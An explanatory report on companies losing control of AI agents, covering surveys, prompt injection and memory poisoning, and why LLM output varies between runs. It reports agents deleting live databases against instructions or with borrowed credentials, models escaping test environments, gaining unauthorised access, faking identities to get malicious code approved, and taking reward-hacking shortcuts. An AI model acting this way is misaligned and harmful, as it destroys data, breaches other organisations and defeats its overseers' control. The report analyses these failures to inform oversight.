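# Losing control of AI agents in companies: inconsistent behaviour, attack, audit and resilience

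## What does it mean for a company to lose control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) picks the next action and other software carries it out. Companies let agents answer customers, correct records, refund money and release computer code. An agent's mistake can move money before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that a person may or may not act on.

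Regulators share the companies' unease. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance for banks, insurers and other financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In the final version, published on 15 October, the board warned that highly autonomous agents "may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Very little in that warning is specific to finance, and a retailer whose agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day has the same problem with smaller sums.

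### One refund, step by step

An LLM is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make one by running an enormous amount of text through a network of numbers, often billions of them, and adjusting those numbers until the program is good at predicting the next token. Further training makes it better at following instructions. The finished program only takes in text and puts out a continuation, so it cannot look up an order or pay anybody. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever it needs to know has to be in the text it receives.

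The rest of the agent is fairly ordinary software. It runs a loop and holds a list of tools, which are programs the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. Suppose a customer writes that her £45 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

1. The software assembles one long text: the retailer's instructions (refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, pass anything above £100 to a member of staff), a description of each tool, and the customer's message.
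2. The LLM continues that text. Its output at this point is a request in a fixed format to call the order-lookup tool with her order number.
3. The software recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: one kettle, £45, delivered twelve days ago.
4. The longer text goes back to the LLM. The output is now a call to the payment tool for £45 to the original card. The software makes the call and the payment system sends the money.
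5. The software adds "refund confirmed" to the text. The LLM's next output is an email to the customer, and the one after that marks the request as finished.

The LLM ran four times to handle one kettle request, or 20,000 times a day if every request is that simple. Nobody specified the sequence of steps beforehand. If the order number had been missing, the LLM might have searched by email address, asked the customer for the number, or guessed. Other tasks are much longer. The Financial Stability Board describes agents that take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can make an error in any of them.

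By contrast, a refund program without an LLM follows a rule written by a programmer: pay if delivery was no more than 30 days ago, the price is no more than £100, and the customer has ticked "damaged". Anyone who reads code can read that rule. A tester can try day 30 and day 31 and be fairly sure how the program will treat earlier and later days. When a customer complains, an engineer can trace her order to the line of code that rejected the refund. Conventional software often goes wrong, and some of it is so large and old that no one person understands all of it, but the faulty rule is in the code, where somebody can find it and change it.

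The agent's refund rule is a sentence of English in its instructions. The LLM's billions of numbers determine how that sentence affects a payment, and the retailer's staff cannot read a refund rule out of them. If every request looked alike, a conventional program with readable rules would be a better choice. The retailer bought the agent because an LLM can often cope with messages that no programmer foresaw, such as one from a customer who writes that the kettle was a wedding present, that she has no order number and that the lid "came in two bits".

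There is no agreed definition of an agent. In the glossary of its June draft, the Financial Stability Board defines agentic AI as systems "designed to autonomously perform complex and extended tasks", which often make decisions and take actions "with limited human oversight". It distinguishes agentic AI from generative AI (AI that makes new text, images or video), though an agent may contain generative AI, as the refund agent does. Under this definition, whether a system is agentic depends on how long and complex its task is and how little people oversee it, so running in a loop is not enough by itself. Refunding one kettle is a fairly simple task, but the refund agent clearly meets the part about oversight, because it handles five thousand requests a day and nobody looks at most of them.

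A hypothetical firm in the same draft shows that even a simple agent can go wrong. The firm's agent has a short, well-defined list of steps, but pairing it with an LLM adds a "stochastic element", or element of chance. The agent might duplicate a task, do things in the wrong order or try something outside its range. At the retailer, that would mean paying for the kettle twice, sending the confirmation before the payment has gone through, or changing the price on the order. The firm keeps its agent away from financial transactions until it has done more testing. The retailer could do that only for a short time, because its agent's job is to pay people.

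### What the company loses

A company has lost control of an agent when it can no longer predict, limit, stop, explain or undo what the agent does. A company can have some of these abilities without the others. The retailer can probably stop its agent within a minute by cancelling the agent's access to the payment system, but it may still not know which of last week's 35,000 decisions were wrong. It can cap every refund at £100 but still be unable to explain why one customer with a cracked lid got a refund and another whose lid was also cracked did not.

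Undoing what an agent has done is often the hardest part. A company may eventually recover a refund sent to the wrong card, but it can't take back an email that told one customer about another customer's order. The Financial Stability Board says unauthorised actions by agents can be "difficult or impossible" for people to override or correct, and that the risks can materialise very quickly.

To stop an agent, somebody also has to notice that it needs stopping. At one minute per request, reading all 5,000 would take 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Checking every request might therefore take the retailer as much staff time as handling the refunds without the agent.

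Clerks are also inconsistent, fall for con artists and forget why they turned a customer down, yet nobody says that a shop has lost control of them. Agents are different partly because of scale. Forty clerks have forty sets of bad habits, and a trick that works on one may not work on the next. An agent varies from run to run, but around one set of tendencies, so a weakness in it is open to all 5,000 customers at once. Agents also interpret instructions differently from staff. The Financial Stability Board had told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but by October it had removed that guideline, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It told firms to recognise instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they are given in unexpected ways. A manager who gives a clerk a loosely worded instruction can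 rely on shared common sense to fill in the rest, but it is risky to rely on an agent to do the same.

Outside the context of companies, researchers often use "loss of control" to mean that nobody, including developers and governments, can still direct an AI system or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, links the likelihood of losing control to "misaligned" systems, whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society more broadly.

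AI agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", according to Scientific American; a sufficiently broad goal and access to the real world are enough for a company to lose control of one. If the retailer tells an agent with a payment tool to settle complaints quickly, the quickest way to settle a complaint about a kettle is to pay, whether or not the lid was cracked. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom the magazine cites, connects such behaviour with an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that achieve the stated goal but violate the designers' intent.

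Still, one event can matter in both senses. In July 2026 an escape from a controlled test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended in a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. For OpenAI this was an operational failure, because the boundaries it had set did not hold. CNA lists it among the incidents that have made policymakers more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards in general, which is a good part of the wider fear.

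### What the agent may do and what it can do

The retailer has authorised its agent to refund up to £100 for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and this is the agent's scope. Its permissions are what its accounts and passwords technically allow, and they may be much wider. For example, the payment system might offer only one kind of login, which can refund any amount on any order. The customer database might have been set up for human staff, who need to edit addresses, so the agent's account can edit them too.

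Scope and permissions also work differently. Scope is written in the instructions, which the LLM processes as text along with the rest of its input, and its output may not conform to them. Permissions are enforced by other software, which checks the agent's credentials regardless of why the agent is acting. If the agent requests a £900 refund and the payment login has no cap, the payment system issues the refund. If the login has a £100 cap, the system returns an error, and the retailer can investigate the unusual request in the log.

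DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final report, in which testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents were not authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These were attempts made during testing. The damage such attempts would do in live service depends largely on the agent's permissions. For example, an agent whose account can only read files cannot delete them, even if someone has manipulated it.

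In its response to the board's consultation, JPMorgan Chase lists practices for governing agents, which include defining "delegated authority" and, separately, "least-privilege access". Least privilege means that an agent gets only the permissions its present task needs. Defining an agent's delegated authority does not by itself limit its permissions.

The gap between an agent's permissions and what the company has decided it may do can also change. The board noted, in passages that PYMNTS quotes, that the actions and capabilities of agents can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". If the marketing department gives the refund agent a tool for issuing vouchers, the agent's permissions grow immediately, even if nobody has decided what it may do with vouchers.

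Tight permissions do not prevent every mistake. An agent that refunds £45 to a customer whose kettle was fine has acted within both its permissions and its authority, but has got the facts wrong. The Financial Stability Board lists erroneous actions separately from unauthorised ones. A cap on the payment login will limit the cost of such errors but will not prevent them.

### Four concerns that make each other worse

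Companies worry about four things in particular. The same request can produce different output on different runs. An outsider can plant instructions in the agent's input that the agent then follows (this is called prompt injection). The company may have to show a customer, an auditor or a regulator that the agent behaves correctly, or that it did so on a given day. And the agent has to keep issuing refunds while its underlying model changes, often on a date chosen by the model provider, the company that runs the LLM. Each problem would be manageable alone, but a weakness in one area undermines the fix for another.

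If an agent wrongly refuses one in every hundred cracked-lid requests, and each run is independent of the last, a single test will miss the fault 99 times out of 100. Fifty tests in a row will all miss it about three times in five. An agent that had passed every test could therefore still give the wrong answer to about 50 customers a day if it handled 5,000 such requests. The Financial Stability Board describes a firm that repeats its tests at different times to look for deviations. This is sensible, but it gives the firm an estimate of how often the agent fails rather than a yes-or-no answer.

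Variation also makes faults harder to investigate. An engineer investigating a complaint about conventional software can usually enter the same order again and see the fault recur. If the retailer reruns the kettle request, the agent may well pay this time. The engineer will learn almost nothing from that about why it refused on Tuesday, so she needs a record from that day.

Attackers benefit from the same property. All 5,000 messages come from outside the company, and someone whose trick fails can send it again, reworded or not, until it works. In the accounts, a refund obtained this way looks much like one the agent granted through its own error. In a slower kind of attack, which the Financial Stability Board calls memory poisoning, the attacker slips bad data into the store of knowledge that an agent consults, and the agent's behaviour shifts over time. Staff could easily mistake this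 for drift, the gradual or sudden change in behaviour that also comes from new models and new tools. Earlier testing gives limited reassurance, because attackers look for messages the testers didn't think of.

The Financial Stability Board warns that providers may replace the model under a product without adequate notice, leaving the firms that use it unaware of a change that could affect performance. If the retailer ran 2,000 test requests in March and the provider swapped the model in April, the results describe a model that no longer handles refunds. A customer's dispute over a refund refused in March is even harder to deal with, because rerunning the same text would use a different model. Going back to the old version may not be possible, and may be unwise if the new one resists an attack that worked on the old one.

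A retailer worried about an outage at its provider can keep a second provider's model ready. The instructions and tools can stay the same, but the second LLM will have different errors and weaknesses, so the retailer has two agents to test and defend. If the second takes over partway through a day, two customers with the same kettle may get different answers that day, and the retailer will need to know which model handled each customer.

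## How often do companies' agents act outside their instructions?

In surveys from 2026, between half and two-thirds of IT and security staff said that an agent at their organisation had overstepped, or that they suspected it had. These figures are shares of organisations, so the retailer would count once whether its agent had overpaid one customer all year or fifty a day. The surveys are therefore very little help in estimating how often any one agent goes wrong. Companies rarely publish figures that would help, such as wrong refunds per thousand requests. The rest of the evidence is a handful of publicly described accidents and some incidents that AI developers have reported from their own tests.

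### What the surveys measured

TechInformed reported on a survey that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research and consulting firm, ran for Cequence Security, which sells security software for applications and agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, ran another with money from Token Security, a vendor that also helped write the questionnaire. Salt Security, which protects APIs (the connections through which programs call one another), published a third survey, by Salt Labs, in *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). The market research firm Vanson Bourne ran a much larger survey. Pogorelec (2026) described it in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* without naming a sponsor.

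| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence Security | August 2026 | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% reported it: 29% with measurable impact, 36% a near miss |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | January 2026, published in April | 418 IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes | Incidents related to AI agents in the past 12 months | 65% had at least one |
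| Salt Labs | Salt Security | October 2026 | More than 380 security and technology professionals | An action the organisation did not intend, expect or explicitly authorise in the past 12 months | 49.8% confirmed or suspected one |
| Vanson Bourne | Not stated | November 2026 | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | What AI may do without human review | More than half in each of five categories of AI |

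EMA's 65% combines the 29% of organisations where an agent's action had a measurable effect and the 36% where somebody caught it before it did material harm. Both are shares of all 202 respondents, or about 59 and 72 organisations. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the smaller figure, 29.2%, as a share of the affected companies only, which would make it 19% of the sample. That is probably a misreading, because 29.2% and the 35.6% that Infosecurity Magazine gives for near misses add up to the 65%. EMA did not break the 29% down by type or severity. Its examples of impact included data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences, so a single £900 refund and a leaked customer database could both be in that group.

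The Cloud Security Alliance asked about "incidents", which need not involve an agent exceeding its scope. The theft of an agent's password would presumably count too. Among organisations that had an incident, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, according to The Paypers. That is about 40%, 28% and 23% of all 418 respondents. Claw Times, relaying Infosecurity Magazine's coverage, adds that 41% reported unintended actions in business processes, or about 27% of all respondents if the base is the same. This second-hand figure is the survey's most relevant one for a retailer with a refund agent.

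None of the alliance's respondents with an incident said that it had no material impact on the business, whereas more than half of EMA's affected organisations had only a near miss. Perhaps the alliance's respondents counted only events that had already done harm as incidents. If so, the two 65% figures match by coincidence, and neither confirms the other.

Salt Labs asked whether an agent had taken "an action that your organization did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". The "or" makes this question very broad. If a customer has lost her order number and the refund agent finds the order by her email address, perhaps nobody at the retailer expected or explicitly authorised that step, but the retailer bought the agent to do that sort of thing. Such steps must be common. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 77% of Salt's respondents have agents that link up tools,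 APIs and other agents in combinations that no one team planned.

Some of the actions in Salt's survey were clearly more serious than an improvised order lookup. Of the respondents who confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action, 53.9% said it involved an external API call or transaction, 41.9% said the agent had modified or deleted data (about 21% of the whole sample), and 32.5% said it had reached data it should not have had. The 49.8% who confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action is a share of all respondents, including the 14% whose organisations had no agents. If that 14% all answered no, the share among organisations with agents was about 58%.

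Vanson Bourne asked managers what their teams' AI could do, not whether agents had misbehaved. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said that it could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. The share was highest, at 59%, for conversational AI and virtual agents, the category that would include the retailer's. Some of the other categories, such as predictive analytics, need not involve agents. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, which is the survey's closest result to a measure of loss of control. With 3,600 respondents, the survey is less affected by chance variation than the others, but it doesn't measure how often agents acted outside their instructions.

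### Which findings hold up

Cequence, Token and Salt all sell products that watch or restrict agents, and alarming figures help them sell. This affects which questions the surveys contain and how the results are presented, though it doesn't make the respondents' answers false. Salt says on its own page that half of organisations "have had an AI do something they did not authorize", but the 49.8% behind this claim includes people who only suspected it. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the problem as "already showing up in production", but EMA also surveyed organisations that were still evaluating agents. About 77% were either scaling agents across departments or moving prototypes into production. In the rest, any overstepping may well have happened during a trial.

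Some headline figures count only suspicions. In *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), by Akeyless, which sells software for managing agents' credentials, 67% of 400 IT and security leaders suspected that agents had gone beyond their intended scope. A repost of survey results from VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, separates confirmed incidents from near misses. It reports that 18% of organisations had a confirmed security incident with an agent and another 36% had a near miss. The combined figure of 54% would look about as alarming as Salt's, but only a third of those organisations had a confirmed incident.

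Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "out of scope" meant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for business customers, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system "without authorizing everything it might do there". Suppose the refund agent corrects a customer's delivery address. Two managers at the retailer might answer EMA's question differently, one calling the change out of scope because the instructions only mention refunds, and the other calling it acceptable because the agent's account allows it.

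Two surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance released in the same month show how much the wording can matter. One was the survey for Token Security, and the other was for Zenity, another agent-security vendor. The Zenity survey, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), found that only 8% of respondents said agents never exceed their intended permissions. A journalist could therefore cite either the 65% that had an incident, from the Token Security survey, or a figure as high as 92% for agents exceeding their permissions.

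The samples are another weakness. If EMA had drawn its 202 respondents at random from all large organisations with agents, its 29% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. That margin does not account for an unrepresentative sample. In EMA's sample, 91% worked in technology functions and 71% worked for organisations with headquarters in North America. Someone whose agent recently deleted a customer list may also be more willing than most to answer a survey about agent security.

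These objections mostly suggest that the published figures are too high, but there is also good reason to think they are too low, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed. In the alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year, and EMA found that 47% had no automated, central inventory of their agents. Only 12.5% of Salt's respondents could consistently trace all their agents' actions from instruction to outcome. Seven of EMA's 202 organisations usually learned from an outsider, such as a customer or partner, that an agent had overstepped. Customers have little reason to report an error in their favour, such as a £45 payment for an undamaged kettle.

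It is hard to say whether these errors make the figures too high or too low overall. The narrower figures still seem more useful than the headlines. They range from 18% to 29%: EMA's 29% with measurable impact, the alliance's roughly 27% with unintended business actions, Salt's 21% with modified or deleted data, and VentureBeat's 18% with a confirmed incident. They answer different questions, and Salt's includes suspicions, so their closeness is probably partly luck. Still, the figures would have to be greatly exaggerated for the true share to be near zero. Consequential mistakes by agents are fairly common among large organisations that use them, even if most organisations in these samples have not reported one. The number of mistakes per thousand tasks remains unknown.

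Another EMA finding depends less on how people define "scope". In the same sample, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33% said that new agents received only the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Many respondents therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile, and people rarely have a motive to make their own security look worse than it is. Several of the accidents that companies and their customers have described began with this kind of broad access.

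### Three accidents in live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Nothing outside the LLM enforced the freeze, and the agent had access to the live data as well as the code under development, so the database accepted the command.

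According to the agent's next output, Lemkin could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and it worked. Replit's account was similar to his. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases matters more than any rewording of the freeze would have, because it narrows the agent's permissions.

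According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026, although nobody had asked it to work on the live system. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Crane wrote that it found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took seconds and also removed the backups.

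Crane had created that credential for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage, so its permissions were again much wider than its purpose required. He blamed Cursor and Railway as well as the model. The newest separate backup he had to hand was about three months old, but Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately. Most of the detail comes from Crane, who had customers to answer to, but the deletion and the recovery are not in dispute. The agent caused the damage while trying to fix a harmless login problem in a test environment. This resembles a danger that Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, described in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), in which an agent makes one wrong decision and then makes things worse with further actions that build on it.

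Amazon and the press disagree about whether an agent was to blame for an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that the interruption had lasted about 13 hours. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

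Amazon confirmed the interruption but rejected the explanation. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the disruption affected only one service, which customers use to examine their cloud costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. AWS later added safeguards, including a requirement that a colleague review access to live systems.

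The two accounts can be reconciled. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, and engineers have long deleted live databases by mistake. But an engineer will usually hesitate before removing something that customers depend on, while an agent may remove it as an ordinary step in finishing its task. Excessive permissions are therefore more dangerous when an agent holds them, even if they are the root cause in both cases. This gives the retailer a reason to cap the payment login before arguing about whether the LLM or the engineer would be to blame for a £900 refund.

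These cases are better evidence about causes than about frequency. All three involve coding agents, which often have powerful access to technical systems, and in each case somebody quickly noticed a deletion. A national newspaper and founders with large followings made the cases public. A refund agent that pays out slightly too often would probably not attract such attention, but it could cost a retailer more over a year than the deletion cost PocketOS.

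### What developers found in their own tests

The companies that build the models also had incidents over the summer, and TechTarget lists several besides the Hugging Face hack. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that hack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which had gone undetected for months. In August Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to try to get a developer to approve malicious code. Days later researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers instead of solving the problem it was given.

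These cases are weak evidence about ordinary deployments. Several of the tests were cybersecurity exercises, in which testers measure a model's capability by giving it difficult technical challenges, such as breaking into a system, that a company would not give a refund agent. Developers may also run such tests many times and with some of a product's usual safeguards switched off, and a list of the worst outcomes leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. A model that oversteps in one run out of a thousand could therefore appear on the list alongside one that does so in every third run. Kimi K3's search for ready-made answers is closer to what a business would worry about, since an agent in ordinary use might take a similar shortcut, but a single reported case is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

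The tests weaken the assumption that an agent with a legitimate task will stay within its boundaries. TechTarget notes that in several cases the model had no malicious objective and used an unintended opening, such as internet access or a configuration error. Retailers also have configuration errors, and fewer specialists looking for them. Anthropic took months to notice one breach, which suggests that even a developer with a strong interest in its models' behaviour can miss what they have done. This makes the surveys' "no known incident" answers a little less reassuring.

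## Why does the same agent answer the same request differently?

Most providers deliberately add randomness to their models' output. Turning it off, where a provider allows that, makes an agent more consistent but usually still not repeatable, because the arithmetic behind each token depends slightly on how busy the server is. Even with a perfectly repeatable LLM, an agent could answer the same request differently because its tools read live databases, which change from one minute to the next.

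### How an LLM's next token comes about

For every token in its vocabulary, an LLM computes a score, or logit. Another program, the sampler, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. It uses the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all tokens. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

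Suppose the refund agent has looked up the kettle order and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. The first begins a call to the payment tool and scores 3, the second begins a request for a photograph and scores 2, and the third begins a refusal and scores 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. The payment token's probability is therefore 20.1 divided by 28.5, or 70.5%.

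| Temperature | Payment (score 3) | Photograph (score 2) | Refusal (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

If 5,000 customers sent this exact request at a temperature of 1, about 175 would get a refusal. In a clear-cut case, the scores would probably be much further apart. Lowering the temperature widens the gap in probability between the two tokens. The payment token is 2.7 times as likely as the photograph token at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so servers skip the random draw and take the token with the highest score. The same text should then give the same scores, the same token at each step and so the same output every time.

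Companies that rent a model often can no longer choose its temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperatures. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which return an error if a customer sets anything but the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is meant for high-volume work and so is a likely choice for a refund agent, can also return an error. Anthropic's newer models accept only a temperature of 1, according to the programming site Real Python.

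Some services offer a seed, a number that makes the sampler's random draws the same each time. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, says some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and server configuration both match. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that the older Chat Completions interface still had a seed, marked as deprecated, and that the newer Responses interface had none. Astra can call tools only through the newer interface, so if the user is right, a company building an agent on Astra cannot set a seed either.

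### Why temperature zero does not make output repeatable

Atil et al. (2024) ran five LLMs ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. The gap between scores using the best answer to each question from the ten runs and scores using the worst reached 70%. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) call this remaining randomness "background temperature".

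It starts with rounding. Computers do this kind of arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits: about 16 in a common version, and usually far fewer in LLM. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

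- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Mathematically, both sums equal 0.1. In the first, the computer would need 22 digits to hold 0.1 + 1e20 exactly, so it rounds the 0.1 away, and subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. The post also describes adding eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals. An LLM's scores come from very long chains of additions, so a different order can change their last digits.

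The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the post changed his mind about why the order varies. Like many engineers, he had attributed it to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most LLMs and spread a calculation over many cores at once. Under that explanation, the chip adds each core's result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which core finishes first.

The explanation is incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, with all its cores working in parallel, and got the same result each time. In some GPU programs, the result can depend on the order in which the cores finish, but that isn't true of the programs an LLM normally uses to generate text. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore produce the same outputs.

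However, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, because handling one at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, and requests join and leave the batch all the time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of requests in the batch can change the way a GPU adds four numbers. When a request is alone, the software splits its sum between two cores to keep both busy, and they compute (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four requests, each core has enough to do without splitting, so a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently.

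A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's result stays the same however many other requests share the batch. Standard LLM servers don't have this property. The number of other customers' messages in the batch affects how the GPU does the sums, although their content doesn't leak into the retailer's request. The retailer can't see or control that number. Its kettle request might share a batch with four others at night and two hundred at noon, and the scores may then differ in their last digits. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) also lists differences in hardware and numerical precision as causes of inconsistent behaviour.

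A change in the last digits of the scores affects which token the model picks only when the top two scores are almost equal. This is rare for any one token but quite likely to happen somewhere in a long output. To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different outputs. The most common one appeared 78 times.

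All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with batch-invariant versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 outputs were then identical. Because only the kernels changed, this is strong evidence for the batch explanation, but it comes from one prompt and one model.

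In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. But after the first mismatch, most pairs shared almost no text before the next mismatch, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. A model that reasons at length before it acts generates more tokens, so its outputs have more chances to diverge. Thinking Machines Lab had switched such reasoning off for its Feynman test, but Anthropic's customers cannot switch it off in Claude Opus 5.5.

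### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up the fastest way of dividing the work at each batch size. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Developers of open-source server software quickly adopted the idea, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang server the same month.

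Later tests showed a larger slowdown. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the server moved the whole batch to the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels could cut a server's throughput by up to 74%.

Both groups propose methods with less overhead. With LLM-42, the server generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, and discards any that don't match before the user sees them. More than half the requests needed no correction. With CoRun, the server processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of identical output with a proof and a test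 of 32 prompts on each of three models. The test outputs were at most eight tokens long, too short to reveal a split like the one in the Feynman experiment. However, the tokens' probabilities also matched exactly, which is a stricter check than comparing words.

CoRun works best for large jobs that keep the batch full. A refund agent that gets few requests at night would spend most of its computation on dummy requests that fill the batch. CoRun's guarantee also holds only while the model, hardware and software stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) points out that kernels are only part of the problem, because the scheduler and the store of earlier calculations determine what the kernels receive.

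Gond and colleagues suggest that cost may be why companies use deterministic serving mainly for "debugging and verification". A retailer that rents its model cannot install kernels on the provider's servers anyway. It could run an open-weight model itself in deterministic mode, but it would need more computing power for the same 5,000 requests and staff to maintain the machines.

### The agent's surroundings

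Even if the retailer did that, its agent would still vary, because the tools return different text at different times. If the order lookup times out, the LLM receives an error message instead of an order, and its next output could be a second lookup, an apology or a refusal. A search of the help pages may rank last year's returns policy above this year's. If a customer writes two minutes before midnight on the thirtieth day, a slow run may not check the date until after midnight, when the request is too late.

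Timing can also affect the order in which information reaches the LLM. OpenAI's changelog describes an Astra feature that lets the model keep working while tools run in the background and receive each result when it is ready. If the refund agent requests the order and the courier's delivery record together, the text it works from depends on which system responds first.

An early difference can change the rest of a run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models attempted 100 tasks ten times each. Runs had diverged by the second step in 18.8% of tasks overall, and in about half of the tasks for a Llama model. The first search query largely determined the steps that followed. At the retailer, a search by email address might bring up the customer's latest order, a toaster, and every later step would then be about the toaster.

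Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, kept the environment fixed with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. Six models, all fairly old by now, each did 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted how many added, removed or replaced tool calls it would take to turn one sequence into the other, divided that by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run looks up an order, pays and sends an email, and another skips the payment, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. Agents were less consistent in the details they filled in for each call, such as names and dates, with an average overlap of 0.69.

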